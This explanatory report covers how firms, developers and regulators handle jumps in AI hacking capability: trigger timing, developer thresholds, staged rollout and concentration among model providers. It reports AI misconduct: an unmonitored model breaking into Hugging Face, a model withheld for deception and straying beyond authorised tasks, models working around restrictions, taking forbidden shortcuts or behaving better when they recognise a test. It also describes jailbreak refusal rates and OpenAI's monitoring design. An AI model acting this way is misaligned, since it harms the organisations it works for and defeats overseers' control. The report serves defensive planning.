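| Government or independent evaluation | Some, if the model is not yet on general sale | A few hours of reading | Testers may use weak defences or be unable to publish their evidence |
| System card | The day of the announcement | A few hours of reading | The developer chooses the tests |
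| Forecasting tournament | Months or years | Free to read, more to commission | Covers only questions that somebody asked |
| Private test tasks | The day the organisation gets access | Days of staff time to build, little to repeat | Useless for models it cannot buy |
| Scenario exercise | Not a forecast | About a day of managers' time | Gives no dates |

For Mythos Preview, the system card came first. AISI's evaluation followed the announcement, the ExploitBench results appeared on 22 May, and Epoch AI published its 7-month estimate on 11 June, more than nine weeks after the model appeared. Using an index to confirm that the general pace has changed takes even longer. Epoch AI has dated one acceleration to April 2024, in an analysis that includes a model from November 2025, about 19 months later.

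Evaluations of a restricted model can still come early enough to be useful, since most attackers do not have it yet. Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Counting on the whole period would be unwise, because GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was ahead of trend even on Epoch AI's figures.

Independent evaluators also depend on the developer for access. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check that evidence.

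The organisation's own test tasks are the most relevant indicator of abilities it would use itself. It should keep them off the internet, where they could end up in a model's training data, and include some that no current model can do. Test tasks work less well for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 a bank outside Project Glasswing could not run anything on Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to block most exploit-building requests to its generally available models, so a bank that tried one would be testing the block and learn little about the model's ability to build exploits.

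Of the items in the table, only forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for dated events and earn points for accuracy, provide dates in advance. Once somebody has written a precise enough question, a trigger can use those dates directly, as in "Act when the median forecast for a complete attack on a defended test network is less than 19 months away."

In a scenario exercise, managers work through an invented event, such as the announcement of a model that can break into their network. The exercise doesn't show whether the event will happen, but managers may well discover that an upgrade they expected to take six months would take nine, because the only supplier who can do it has a waiting list. They would then need to set an earlier trigger for starting the upgrade.

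### Why training compute is a poor alarm

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many laws and company safety policies use it as a stand-in for danger, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. This worked reasonably well while progress came mainly from bigger training runs.

Using a training-compute threshold to spot capability jumps works much less well now. In a post of 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. None of these models would have triggered an alarm set at 10^26. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid improvement in training methods.

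The low figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Mythos to have used more than 10^26. An alarm set at that level might therefore have caught Mythos, the most important model to catch. Nesov also guessed that methods new in 2026 had cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If so, a threshold correctly set at 3 × 10^26 at the start of the year should have been lowered to 10^26 by the end.

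An alarm based on training compute can also be false. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came from a very large training run, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was widely seen as a disappointment. It scored 137 on Anthropic's index, 12 points below OpenAI's o3.

Outsiders usually do not know how much compute an AI company uses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that people tend to overestimate the company's use, according to 机器之心. A bank relying on public estimates would have had the wrong figure, and compute is a misleading measure of capability even when the figure is right.

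### How early to set the trigger

Suppose the bank's network upgrade takes six months. The bank decides what level of AI hacking ability would make its present network unsafe, extends the recent trend to estimate when AI will reach that level, and starts work ten months before then. If progress stays on trend, the bank finishes with four months to spare.

If a new model is *J* months ahead of trend, it can reach the unsafe level *J* months early, which in the worst case cuts the warning time from *W* months to *W* − *J*. With 10 months of warning on the trend, a 7-month jump leaves 3 months, half of what the upgrade needs. A 13-month jump leaves none, and the dangerous model could appear three months before the trigger was due to go off.

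To finish in time, the bank therefore needs

warning on the trend ≥ time to upgrade + size of jump + delay in noticing

An organisation that notices immediately needs 13 months of warning (6 + 7) to withstand a 7-month jump and 19 months (6 + 13) to withstand a 13-month jump. A one-month delay in reading the evidence adds a month to both figures.

An earlier trigger gives more time for the upgrade to become pointless. Progress might stall, or the bank might replace the vulnerable system for other reasons. If the chance of that is 3% in each month (an assumption for the sake of the example), the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.97^*W*:

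| Warning on the trend | Left after a 7-month jump | Left after a 13-month jump | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3 months | 0 | 26% |
| 13 months | 6 months | 0 | 33% |
| 19 months | 12 months | 6 months | 44% |

A bank with ten such triggers should expect three or four false alarms with the 13-month setting and four or five with the 19-month one.

Whether the extra six months are worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose the upgrade costs £400,000 plus £10,000 a month to run, and a successful attack would cost £5 million. Moving the trigger from 13 to 19 months adds about £45,000 in expected false-alarm costs and at most £60,000 in running costs. That is worth paying if the chance that a jump of between 7 and 13 months catches the organisation unprepared is above roughly 2%.

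Nobody knows that chance. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months describes the uncertainty about one past jump, not the range of future jumps. The next one could be larger than 13 months or never come. The bank could reasonably choose the 19-month trigger because an attack would cost much more than a false alarm, but it cannot claim to have covered 95% of cases.

The bank must also convert the months into levels it can observe. On an index that rises 14 points a year, the 13-month trigger is about 15 points below the unsafe level and the 19-month trigger is about 22 points below it. On AISI's measure of task length, the conversion depends on the doubling time. If the bank fears a model that can reliably do 20-hour hacking tasks, and the length doubles every 4.7 months, the 13-month trigger is at about 2.9 hours and the 19-month trigger is at about 1.2 hours.

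An error in the estimated trend can do as much damage as a jump. A bank that used AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling would have set its 13-month trigger at 6.5 hours. At the faster rate, models would go from 6.5 hours to 20 hours in less than 8 months. After a 7-month jump, the bank would have less than a month left. It should recalculate its triggers whenever AISI revises the trend.

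Shortening the upgrade is often cheaper than moving the trigger. The bank could set an early trigger at 19 months for inexpensive work, such as the design and the supplier contract, and a later one for the building. If that preparation cuts the remaining work from six months to three, a 10-month trigger for the building leaves enough time even after a 7-month jump. A false alarm at 19 months would waste only the cost of the plans.

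## What developers and users do when a jump is found

Developers see a new ability before anyone else and decide who can use it. Their customers then have to decide how far to trust the stronger model. Everyone else has to assume that an attacker may soon have that model or a similar one.

### How developers define a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first company policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

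OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and even while developing a Critical one. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

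Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind
- having enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation to sabotage it
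- automating research, above all research on AI itself

None of the four concerns hacking, the ability for which Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has tried hardest to define an exact threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. Gains compound, so doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain. If better methods and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would produce an 81-fold gain.

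Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework also sets lower alert levels, meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

### When they test, and with what margin

OpenAI tests models during development and again before release. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its staff use, the company has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Outsiders may therefore learn of a jump a month after the company recognises it.

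An alert level gives advance warning only of jumps smaller than the gap between it and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 points and the alert level is 90. If each new model gains 4 points, the alert goes off at least two models before one crosses the threshold. But a model that jumps from 88 to 101 sets off the alert and crosses the threshold at the same time.

Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy relies on written arguments about risk instead of fixed safety levels.

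A developer can also leave a margin by reversing the burden of proof, so that it acts unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI did this with its Astra model in August 2026, tightening security because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). With this approach, nobody has to guess how big the next jump will be. But as models approach a threshold, the developer will be able to rule out less and less, and it will either act almost every time or start to dispute its own rule. Anthropic was already finding in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold took more subjective judgement than it liked.

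Both kinds of margin also fail if the developer does not monitor the model. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests. Nobody was monitoring the model because the developer had underestimated its abilities, according to OpenAI's chief scientist (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A large jump also weakens the evidence from older models at a time when developers most need good evidence. Developers take some reassurance from the good behaviour of earlier models because they assume the next will be similar. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave this argument less weight than usual for Mythos Preview, because the gap in ability between that model and its predecessor was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

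### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It then advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to follow the advice. A committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. The board and the trust must also approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much the same risk.

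At both companies, then, the executives who normally make the decision also need the model to earn money. Outsiders have gained some influence. Anthropic must get an external review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

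People disagree about how binding the policies are. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't honour. Customers cannot reliably predict from these documents when a provider will hold a model back.

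### Release, restrict, delay or withhold

A developer that finds a jump can release the model with stronger safeguards, give it only to selected users, delay its release while building protections, or not release it at all. Several decisions in 2026 combined these options.

Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to its own staff. Early signs in training were strong enough that, before allowing internal use, the company held a 24-hour review, its first, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the start of internal use to 24 February. Staff then found that the model could, on its own, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 7 April the company gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allow only security work.

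Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict the model. It had judged catastrophic risk to be low in all four areas the policy covers, and restricted the model because attackers could use the same skill as defenders to find flaws. The episode is reassuring about Anthropic's judgement but less so about thresholds, because the policy had no threshold for the ability behind the spring's most consequential release decision.

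The partners got a head start. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Firms outside the group had to wait for the partners' fixes and could not try the model on their own software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window" and stresses that it is brief. Just under five months after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI put a model on general release that scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test on which Mythos Preview had gained full control on about half the flaws.

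That model was GPT-6 Astra. Some of the ExploitBench flaws could have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also watched it build a complete attack on a well-defended browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

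By then the company had slowed down. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If those checks point to a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. The trigger is well designed because the activity stops when staff are unsure. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, which is less than a fifth of all the company's computing.

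OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first only selected testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting past the refusals at least once. They would also have to get past separate detectors and checks on their account.

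On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

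OpenAI released a model at its highest danger level for hacking and withheld the next one because of its behaviour. The earlier Astra had done well on the same kind of test. Given very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a forbidden shortcut, Astra never tried the shortcut, while Sol without its usual safeguards tried it in 56% of runs. Good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next, even within a product line. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so a customer who had planned around the October release waited about a month. Other waits could be longer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run.

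In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which covers new weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

The doubt seems justified. A test can show that a finished model is below the threshold, but it gives little indication of how far above it the next model might be. The new-weapons threshold is also unusually hard to test, because it depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist through a whole project, from design to use, and nobody can safely run the project to find out. Testers have to infer the answer from expert opinion and from trials on parts of the work. Anthropic reworded this threshold as recently as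 May 2026 to fit the danger better, so there is no long series of results to show a trend. An organisation should therefore not count on a biology warning arriving one model early, although none of this shows that the judgement on Mythos 5.2 was wrong.

### When an organisation's own model becomes more capable

Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claims and draft payments, and the provider releases a much stronger version. The insurer should keep the old version running at first. Providers often offer both a dated version and a general name that always points to the newest one, so an insurer that uses the general name may get the new model without choosing to. Keeping the old version has few drawbacks apart from the missed improvements, but it only delays the switch, because the provider will eventually retire that version. A firm that bought its model as part of another company's software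 may only be able to avoid the new version by turning the feature off. Keeping the old version also doesn't stop claimants from using the new model to forge documents.

The insurer can use this time to retest. It can rerun its old claims to check that the new model still gets them right, which takes a few days if the tests exist and weeks if somebody has to write them. The insurer also needs new tests, because the old ones cover only what the old model could do. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's skill in software made it better at working around restrictions, and that it sometimes took worrying actions to get past an obstacle. A model that used to give up when it lacked access to a file may now find another way to open it.

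OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest how to look for this. In one, the testers watch what the model does just after a reviewing system has refused its action. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer method, and fails if it tries a similar command again or exploits a badly configured system to get round the refusal. The insurer could give the model a claim that it cannot settle honestly, leave a dummy password for a supervisor's account in a nearby folder, and see whether the model uses the password. These tests can be falsely reassuring, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would at work.

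Next, the insurer should reapprove the model's tools and permissions from scratch. Whoever let the old model send emails or change customer records assumed it would do so clumsily and only when asked. Reapproval mostly takes up the time of the people responsible for each system, and some work will stop while they decide. When it fails, it is usually because a manager facing 200 permissions approves them all in an afternoon. It is better to remove every permission that lets the model move money, delete records or contact outsiders, and restore each only when its owner can explain why the model needs it.

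The last step is to widen access in stages, starting with a small share of claims. Statistics gives a rough guide to how long each stage should last. If the model handles *n* claims without a serious error, one can be 95% confident that

true rate of serious errors < 3 / *n*

If the new model handles 300 claims without a serious error, the insurer can conclude only that the rate of such errors is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer needs 3,000 claims without one. With 1,000 claims a day and 5% going to the new model, that takes 60 working days. Sending 20% shortens this to 15 days but exposes four times as many customers each day if something is wrong. Running two versions side by side also costs money, and staff have to check the results closely enough to notice a serious error.

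Staging fails if the early claims are easier than the later ones, which happens when managers choose a cautious team or a simple product to go first. The insurer should therefore pick the early claims at random. Staging also fails if the old version is no longer available when a problem shows up, so the insurer should finish the last stage well before the provider retires that version.

OpenAI warns that its safeguards on Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a customer's software calls the model directly, the task stops. An insurer that processes claims overnight should count these stops during the trial and arrange for someone to handle the unfinished claims in the morning.

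### When the model belongs to somebody else

Many organisations face danger from models they do not use. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England, the FCA and HM Treasury addressed this in a joint statement of 15 May 2026 on leading AI models and cyber resilience. They want financial firms to act in five areas, but add in a note that they do not intend to introduce new expectations.

**Governance and strategy.** Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set a direction and oversee the people managing it. Firms should consider whether their insurance is appropriate, and their spending should reflect the threat, including the greater danger to old systems whose makers no longer support them. Faster patching does not help these systems because nobody issues updates for them, so a firm has to replace them or cut them off from the rest of the network.

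Firms should be able to rank and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where suitable. The authorities give no figures, so each firm has to work out how many vulnerabilities it must be able to fix in a month, and what to do if it can't.

Firms should know which outside applications, software libraries and services are connected to their networks, including open-source software, and be ready to deal with large numbers of flaws that others report. With an up-to-date list, a bank can find out in minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affects it, when it might otherwise spend the most dangerous days searching.

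**Protection.** Firms should control who can access which systems, secure their networks and protect their data, so that an attacker using AI has less to attack. They should also consider automated and AI-based defences that work as fast as such an attack. The law firm Baker McKenzie says it is unclear whether the authorities mean every financial firm or only those that use leading AI models, and advises firms to write down the reasons for their choice. An AI defence may lock out real customers, and it adds another service that depends on a model provider.

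**Response and recovery.** Firms should be able to recover quickly from a successful attack. On this point, the authorities mostly refer to a set of effective practices that UK financial regulators published in October 2025.

Baker McKenzie reads the statement as a signal of how supervisors will apply existing rules. A bank's controls that were adequate in 2025 may be inadequate now, even though neither the rules nor the controls have changed. This reading is sensible, and a compliance team looking only for new obligations would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do. The firm also suggests that the regulator may be worried about AI behaving unpredictably and creating new weaknesses, but the statement is about malicious use.

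### A patching backlog

Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published for 21 notable organisations whose software is part of the Glasswing effort. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

A bank team that received and cleared 100 serious flaws a month in 2025 would receive 242 in April and 362 in May if its inflow rose by the same proportions. It would still clear 100 a month, so its backlog would be 142 at the end of April and 404 at the end of May. The table shows how a larger team would fare.

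| Flaws the team can clear in a month | Backlog after April | Backlog after May | Time to clear the May backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 142 | 404 | about 4 months |
| 200 | 42 | 204 | about 1 month |
| 300 | 0 | 62 | about 6 days |

The last column also shows how long a flaw that arrived at the end of May would wait if the team worked strictly in order of arrival. Four months is a long time to leave a serious flaw open when attackers have better tools for exploiting it. If 362 flaws kept arriving every month, the team would have to clear almost 500 a month to remove the backlog by the end of August.

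The bank probably cannot hire that many people, so it will have to choose which flaws to fix first. Suppose a tenth of the flaws are in systems that anyone on the internet can reach. About 60 of these would arrive over the two months, and the original team could fix all of them and 140 others. The backlog would still be 404, but it would be much less dangerous. A flaw ranked near the bottom may still matter, though, because Cloudflare, a network company, and Palo Alto Networks both noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The bank should at least check whether its postponed flaws could help an attacker reach something valuable.

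Automatic updates would clear the queue faster but, as the authorities also mention, updates sometimes break things. If one update in a hundred breaks something (a made-up rate), a team that installs 100 a month has one breakage and a team that installs 362 has three or four. Testing each update on a copy of the system first would prevent some of these breakages but delay every update a little.

Epoch AI's figures may not apply to a given bank, because they count flaws in the products of 21 organisations and a bank uses only some of them. Part of the rise probably reflects the extra searching that Project Glasswing's free model use made possible, and OpenAI was paying for similar work through its Daybreak programme. The figures therefore don't show that AI has become two or three times better at finding flaws.

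The cause of the rise matters for the patching team's budget, though it doesn't change the number of flaws waiting in May. If most of the rise came from a burst of spending on old code, the number of new flaws should fall once the searchers have found the easier ones, and temporary staff may be enough. If the models are the main cause, each stronger model may bring another increase. Epoch AI expected the counts to keep growing in the short run because flaws take time to reach the public record. A bank could reasonably hire contractors first and review the number of new flaws after a few months before creating permanent posts.

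## Mapping dependence on model providers

The bank can plan for the loss of a model only if it knows which of its services rely on that model. It first needs a dependency register, a table that lists the models each service relies on and the companies behind those models. UK resilience rules already require firms to map the resources that support each important business service, and Shelby points out that an AI system supporting such a service is one of those resources.

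### Building the register

Mapping works best when it starts from the important business services, because a list that starts from the technology will mostly contain what the IT department already knows about. For each service, someone follows a real case from the customer's request to the result and checks at every step whether software is classifying, predicting or writing something. Tracing a mortgage application might reveal a tool that reads payslips, a credit model and a chatbot that answers questions about progress. All of them go on the list, whether the firm built the component, bought it inside another product or calls a provider's model directly.

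The firm then traces each component through its suppliers to find the model and its version, the provider, the cloud company whose computers run the model, and the network companies that carry and filter the traffic. The last two matter because a model can be in perfect order and still be unreachable. A building society's register might begin like this:

| Business service | AI component | How the firm gets it | Provider | Cloud host | Network layer |
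|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Fraud screening | Inside bought software | C | X | Unknown (asked 3 March) |
| Mortgage applications | Payslip reader | Inside bought software | A | X | P |
| Customer enquiries | Chat assistant | Direct from the provider | B | Y | P |
| Complaints | Letter drafting | Through a cloud company | A | X | P |

The "unknown" is worth recording, with a date, because a blank cell could mean that nobody considered the question. Providers A and C are separate companies, but even these four rows show that a failure at Cloud X would stop card payments, mortgages and complaints together, which the firm's contracts would not show.

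The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. The FSB considers chips the most concentrated layer, but most firms can reasonably leave them out of their mapping, since a shortage of new chips would not shut down a service that is already running.

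### Where registers miss things

Firms usually overlook AI in purchased software, partly because a vendor can add it in an update long after the firm approved the product. Shelby adds that a delivery team may build a model into a workflow without telling whoever keeps the register. The people who check models for accuracy and fairness also rarely share a register with the people responsible for resilience, so a firm can know a model well without having asked which service would stop without it.

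Procurement records miss anything a firm obtained without a contract. The FSB gives open-source software libraries and pre-trained models as examples, and notes that firms have little recourse if the software has a serious bug. Some firms that modify an outside model call the result "internally developed", while others call it "third-party". The first label can also unintentionally leave the dependence on an outside developer out of the register.

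Even a complete register goes out of date. The Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members discussed how little control firms may have over changes that vendors make, often at short notice. A firm can ask for a contract term that requires vendors to announce a change of model or host, but a small customer may not get one.

It therefore helps to search for dependencies in more than one way. Invoices show what the firm pays for, and network logs show which providers its computers contact. A provider's outage can also reveal dependencies, if somebody asks every team the next morning what stopped working.

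Two searches also allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose invoices reveal 20 AI components and network logs reveal 15, with 10 on both lists. If the searches are independent,

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The firm has found 25 different components, so about five are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss some components for the same reason. For example, a model that runs on a software vendor's own computers does not appear on AI invoices or in logs of traffic to AI providers, so only the vendor can disclose it.

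### Sorting dependencies by what would happen without them

A register of 60 components is too long to treat evenly. Shelby's Criticality-Substitutability Matrix sorts them by two properties. Criticality is how much the component contributes to an important business service, and so how badly its failure would affect that service. Substitutability is how easily the service could continue without it, and has three classes:

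- A component is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or fixed rules, within its impact tolerance.
- It is *irreducible* if the service would stop.

Combining these classes with high or low criticality gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment |
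|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to engineer a replacement |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

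Shelby's list of tiers omits components of low criticality that are degradable, which fit most naturally in Tier 4.

Only the definition of "degradable" refers to the impact tolerance, while "substitutable" depends on whatever time the firm finds acceptable. A firm could therefore accept six weeks to change providers and put the component in Tier 2, even though the service can tolerate only four hours of disruption. It is safer to hold both classes to the impact tolerance. A component that takes six weeks to replace and has no manual path is then irreducible for planning purposes. Shelby describes the matrix as a qualitative instrument and suggests a numerical score for the effort and time of switching as the next step.

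Shelby works through three examples. The customer-service assistant is highly critical but has a staffed contact centre behind it, which makes it degradable and puts it in Tier 2. The danger is that managers will see an underused contact centre and shrink it. Suppose customers send 2,000 queries a day and one person can answer 50. The firm needs 40 people to do without the assistant. If it has let the team fall to 25, then 750 queries a day go unanswered, and the assistant has drifted towards Tier 1 without anyone changing the register. The headcount therefore belongs in the register, next to the tier. (How to keep such fallbacks usable is a matter for the continuity plan.)

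The owner of the transaction-monitoring model scrapped the old fixed rules. The model is critical and has no alternative, so it belongs in Tier 1. The firm can accept the exposure with the board's knowledge, or pay to maintain a set of fallback rules and move the model to Tier 2. In either case, the firm has to watch the model for silent degradation.

In the last example, one provider supplies the customer-service assistant, several internal productivity tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. If the provider fails, they all stop at once, even though none may look alarming in its own row. The fallbacks may also need the same people, as staff who would have read documents by hand may already be answering the phones. Shelby therefore assesses the provider as a dependency in its own right, and would treat it as a possible critical third party, a supplier important enough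 for direct oversight by the authorities.

### Putting a number on concentration

To compare layers, or this year with last, a firm can use the measure that competition authorities apply to markets, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One takes each provider's share of the firm's AI-dependent services, squares it and adds up the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A firm with one provider scores 1, and a firm that divides its services equally among *n* providers scores 1/*n*. The score is also the probability that two services drawn at random, with replacement, depend on the same provider.

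Suppose the building society has twelve AI-dependent services, seven on Provider A, three on B and two on C. Then

*H* = (7/12)² + (3/12)² + (2/12)² = 62/144 ≈ 0.43

Dividing 1 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal providers, here about 2.3. But A and C share Cloud X, so at the cloud layer nine services depend on one host and three on another:

*H* = (9/12)² + (3/12)² = 90/144 ≈ 0.63

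That is equivalent to 1.6 equal hosts. If Network P carries the traffic for all three providers, the score at the network layer is 1. A board that sees only the provider score will think the firm is more diversified than it is, so the firm should report every layer it has traced.

The score doesn't account for how critical each service is, so a tool that drafts letters counts as much as one that screens card payments. A firm can therefore improve its score by adding minor uses of AI. If the building society introduces a note-taking tool from Provider B into four more services, the split becomes seven, seven and two, and the score falls from 0.43 to 0.40, although the existing services are no safer.

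It also leaves out the time needed to switch. Suppose an outage at A would cost the firm £1,000 a day for each of A's seven services, and the firm could move them to another provider in two days. Losing A would cost £14,000. If C's two services would cost £50,000 a day each and take 60 days to move, losing C would cost £6 million, over 400 times as much, although C has the smallest share. Multiplying daily cost by days to switch is crude, since costs rarely stay constant for two months, but it shows which provider deserves attention first.

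The formula also does not suit a service that needs several providers at once. If a claims process uses provider A's model to read documents, B's to check them and C's to write the reply, an outage at any of the three stops the process. If each provider is available 99% of the time and fails independently, the process works only about 97% of the time. The firm looks diversified, but the process is more likely to fail than if it relied on one such provider. Spreading services across providers limits how many can fail together, but it does not give any single service a backup.

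### How concentrated the sector is

A firm can score its own dependence on model providers but not its competitors' dependence. Surveys by financial authorities are the best substitute for those missing scores. They collect answers from the firms that depend on the models, whereas an investor's estimate of market share usually measures spending across the whole economy.

The most recent UK survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted jointly with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers implemented 39% of the AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Different firms answered in different years, so the exact increases are unreliable, but dependence seems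 to have grown fastest in the systems where an interruption would do the most harm. In the survey, 34% of firms cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on using them.

The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The sector's concentration score would be about 0.21 if the three had equal shares and the rest of the market were scattered among tiny companies, but about 0.62 if one of the three had nearly all of the 79%. The figure also counts relationships rather than volume of use, so the cloud that runs a bank's payments counts the same as the one that runs its staff newsletter.

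The UK figures for model providers are older. The FSB reports that the top three accounted for 44% of the model providers firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. That figure may be well out of date. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models accounted for 17% of AI use cases. In the 2026 survey, generative AI, a largely overlapping category, made up 56% of reported systems.

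International evidence suggests heavier concentration. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations, including banks, financial technology companies, AI vendors and regulators. Among financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Firms could name several providers, and a firm that uses OpenAI only to summarise meetings counts as much as one that uses it to settle claims, so these percentages are not market shares. The average financial firm named at least 2.6 providers, so many firms already have a second provider, though perhaps not for the service that would need one. These figures also do not show whether both providers would fail at the same time.

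In a section of the Cambridge report, economists from the Bank for International Settlements and a co-author write that the top five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models that respondents used. In the report's chart of all responses, the top five have a lower share, between 68% and 77% of mentions, depending on whether one includes the category "others". The market is still concentrated, but the 80% figure should be used with some caution.

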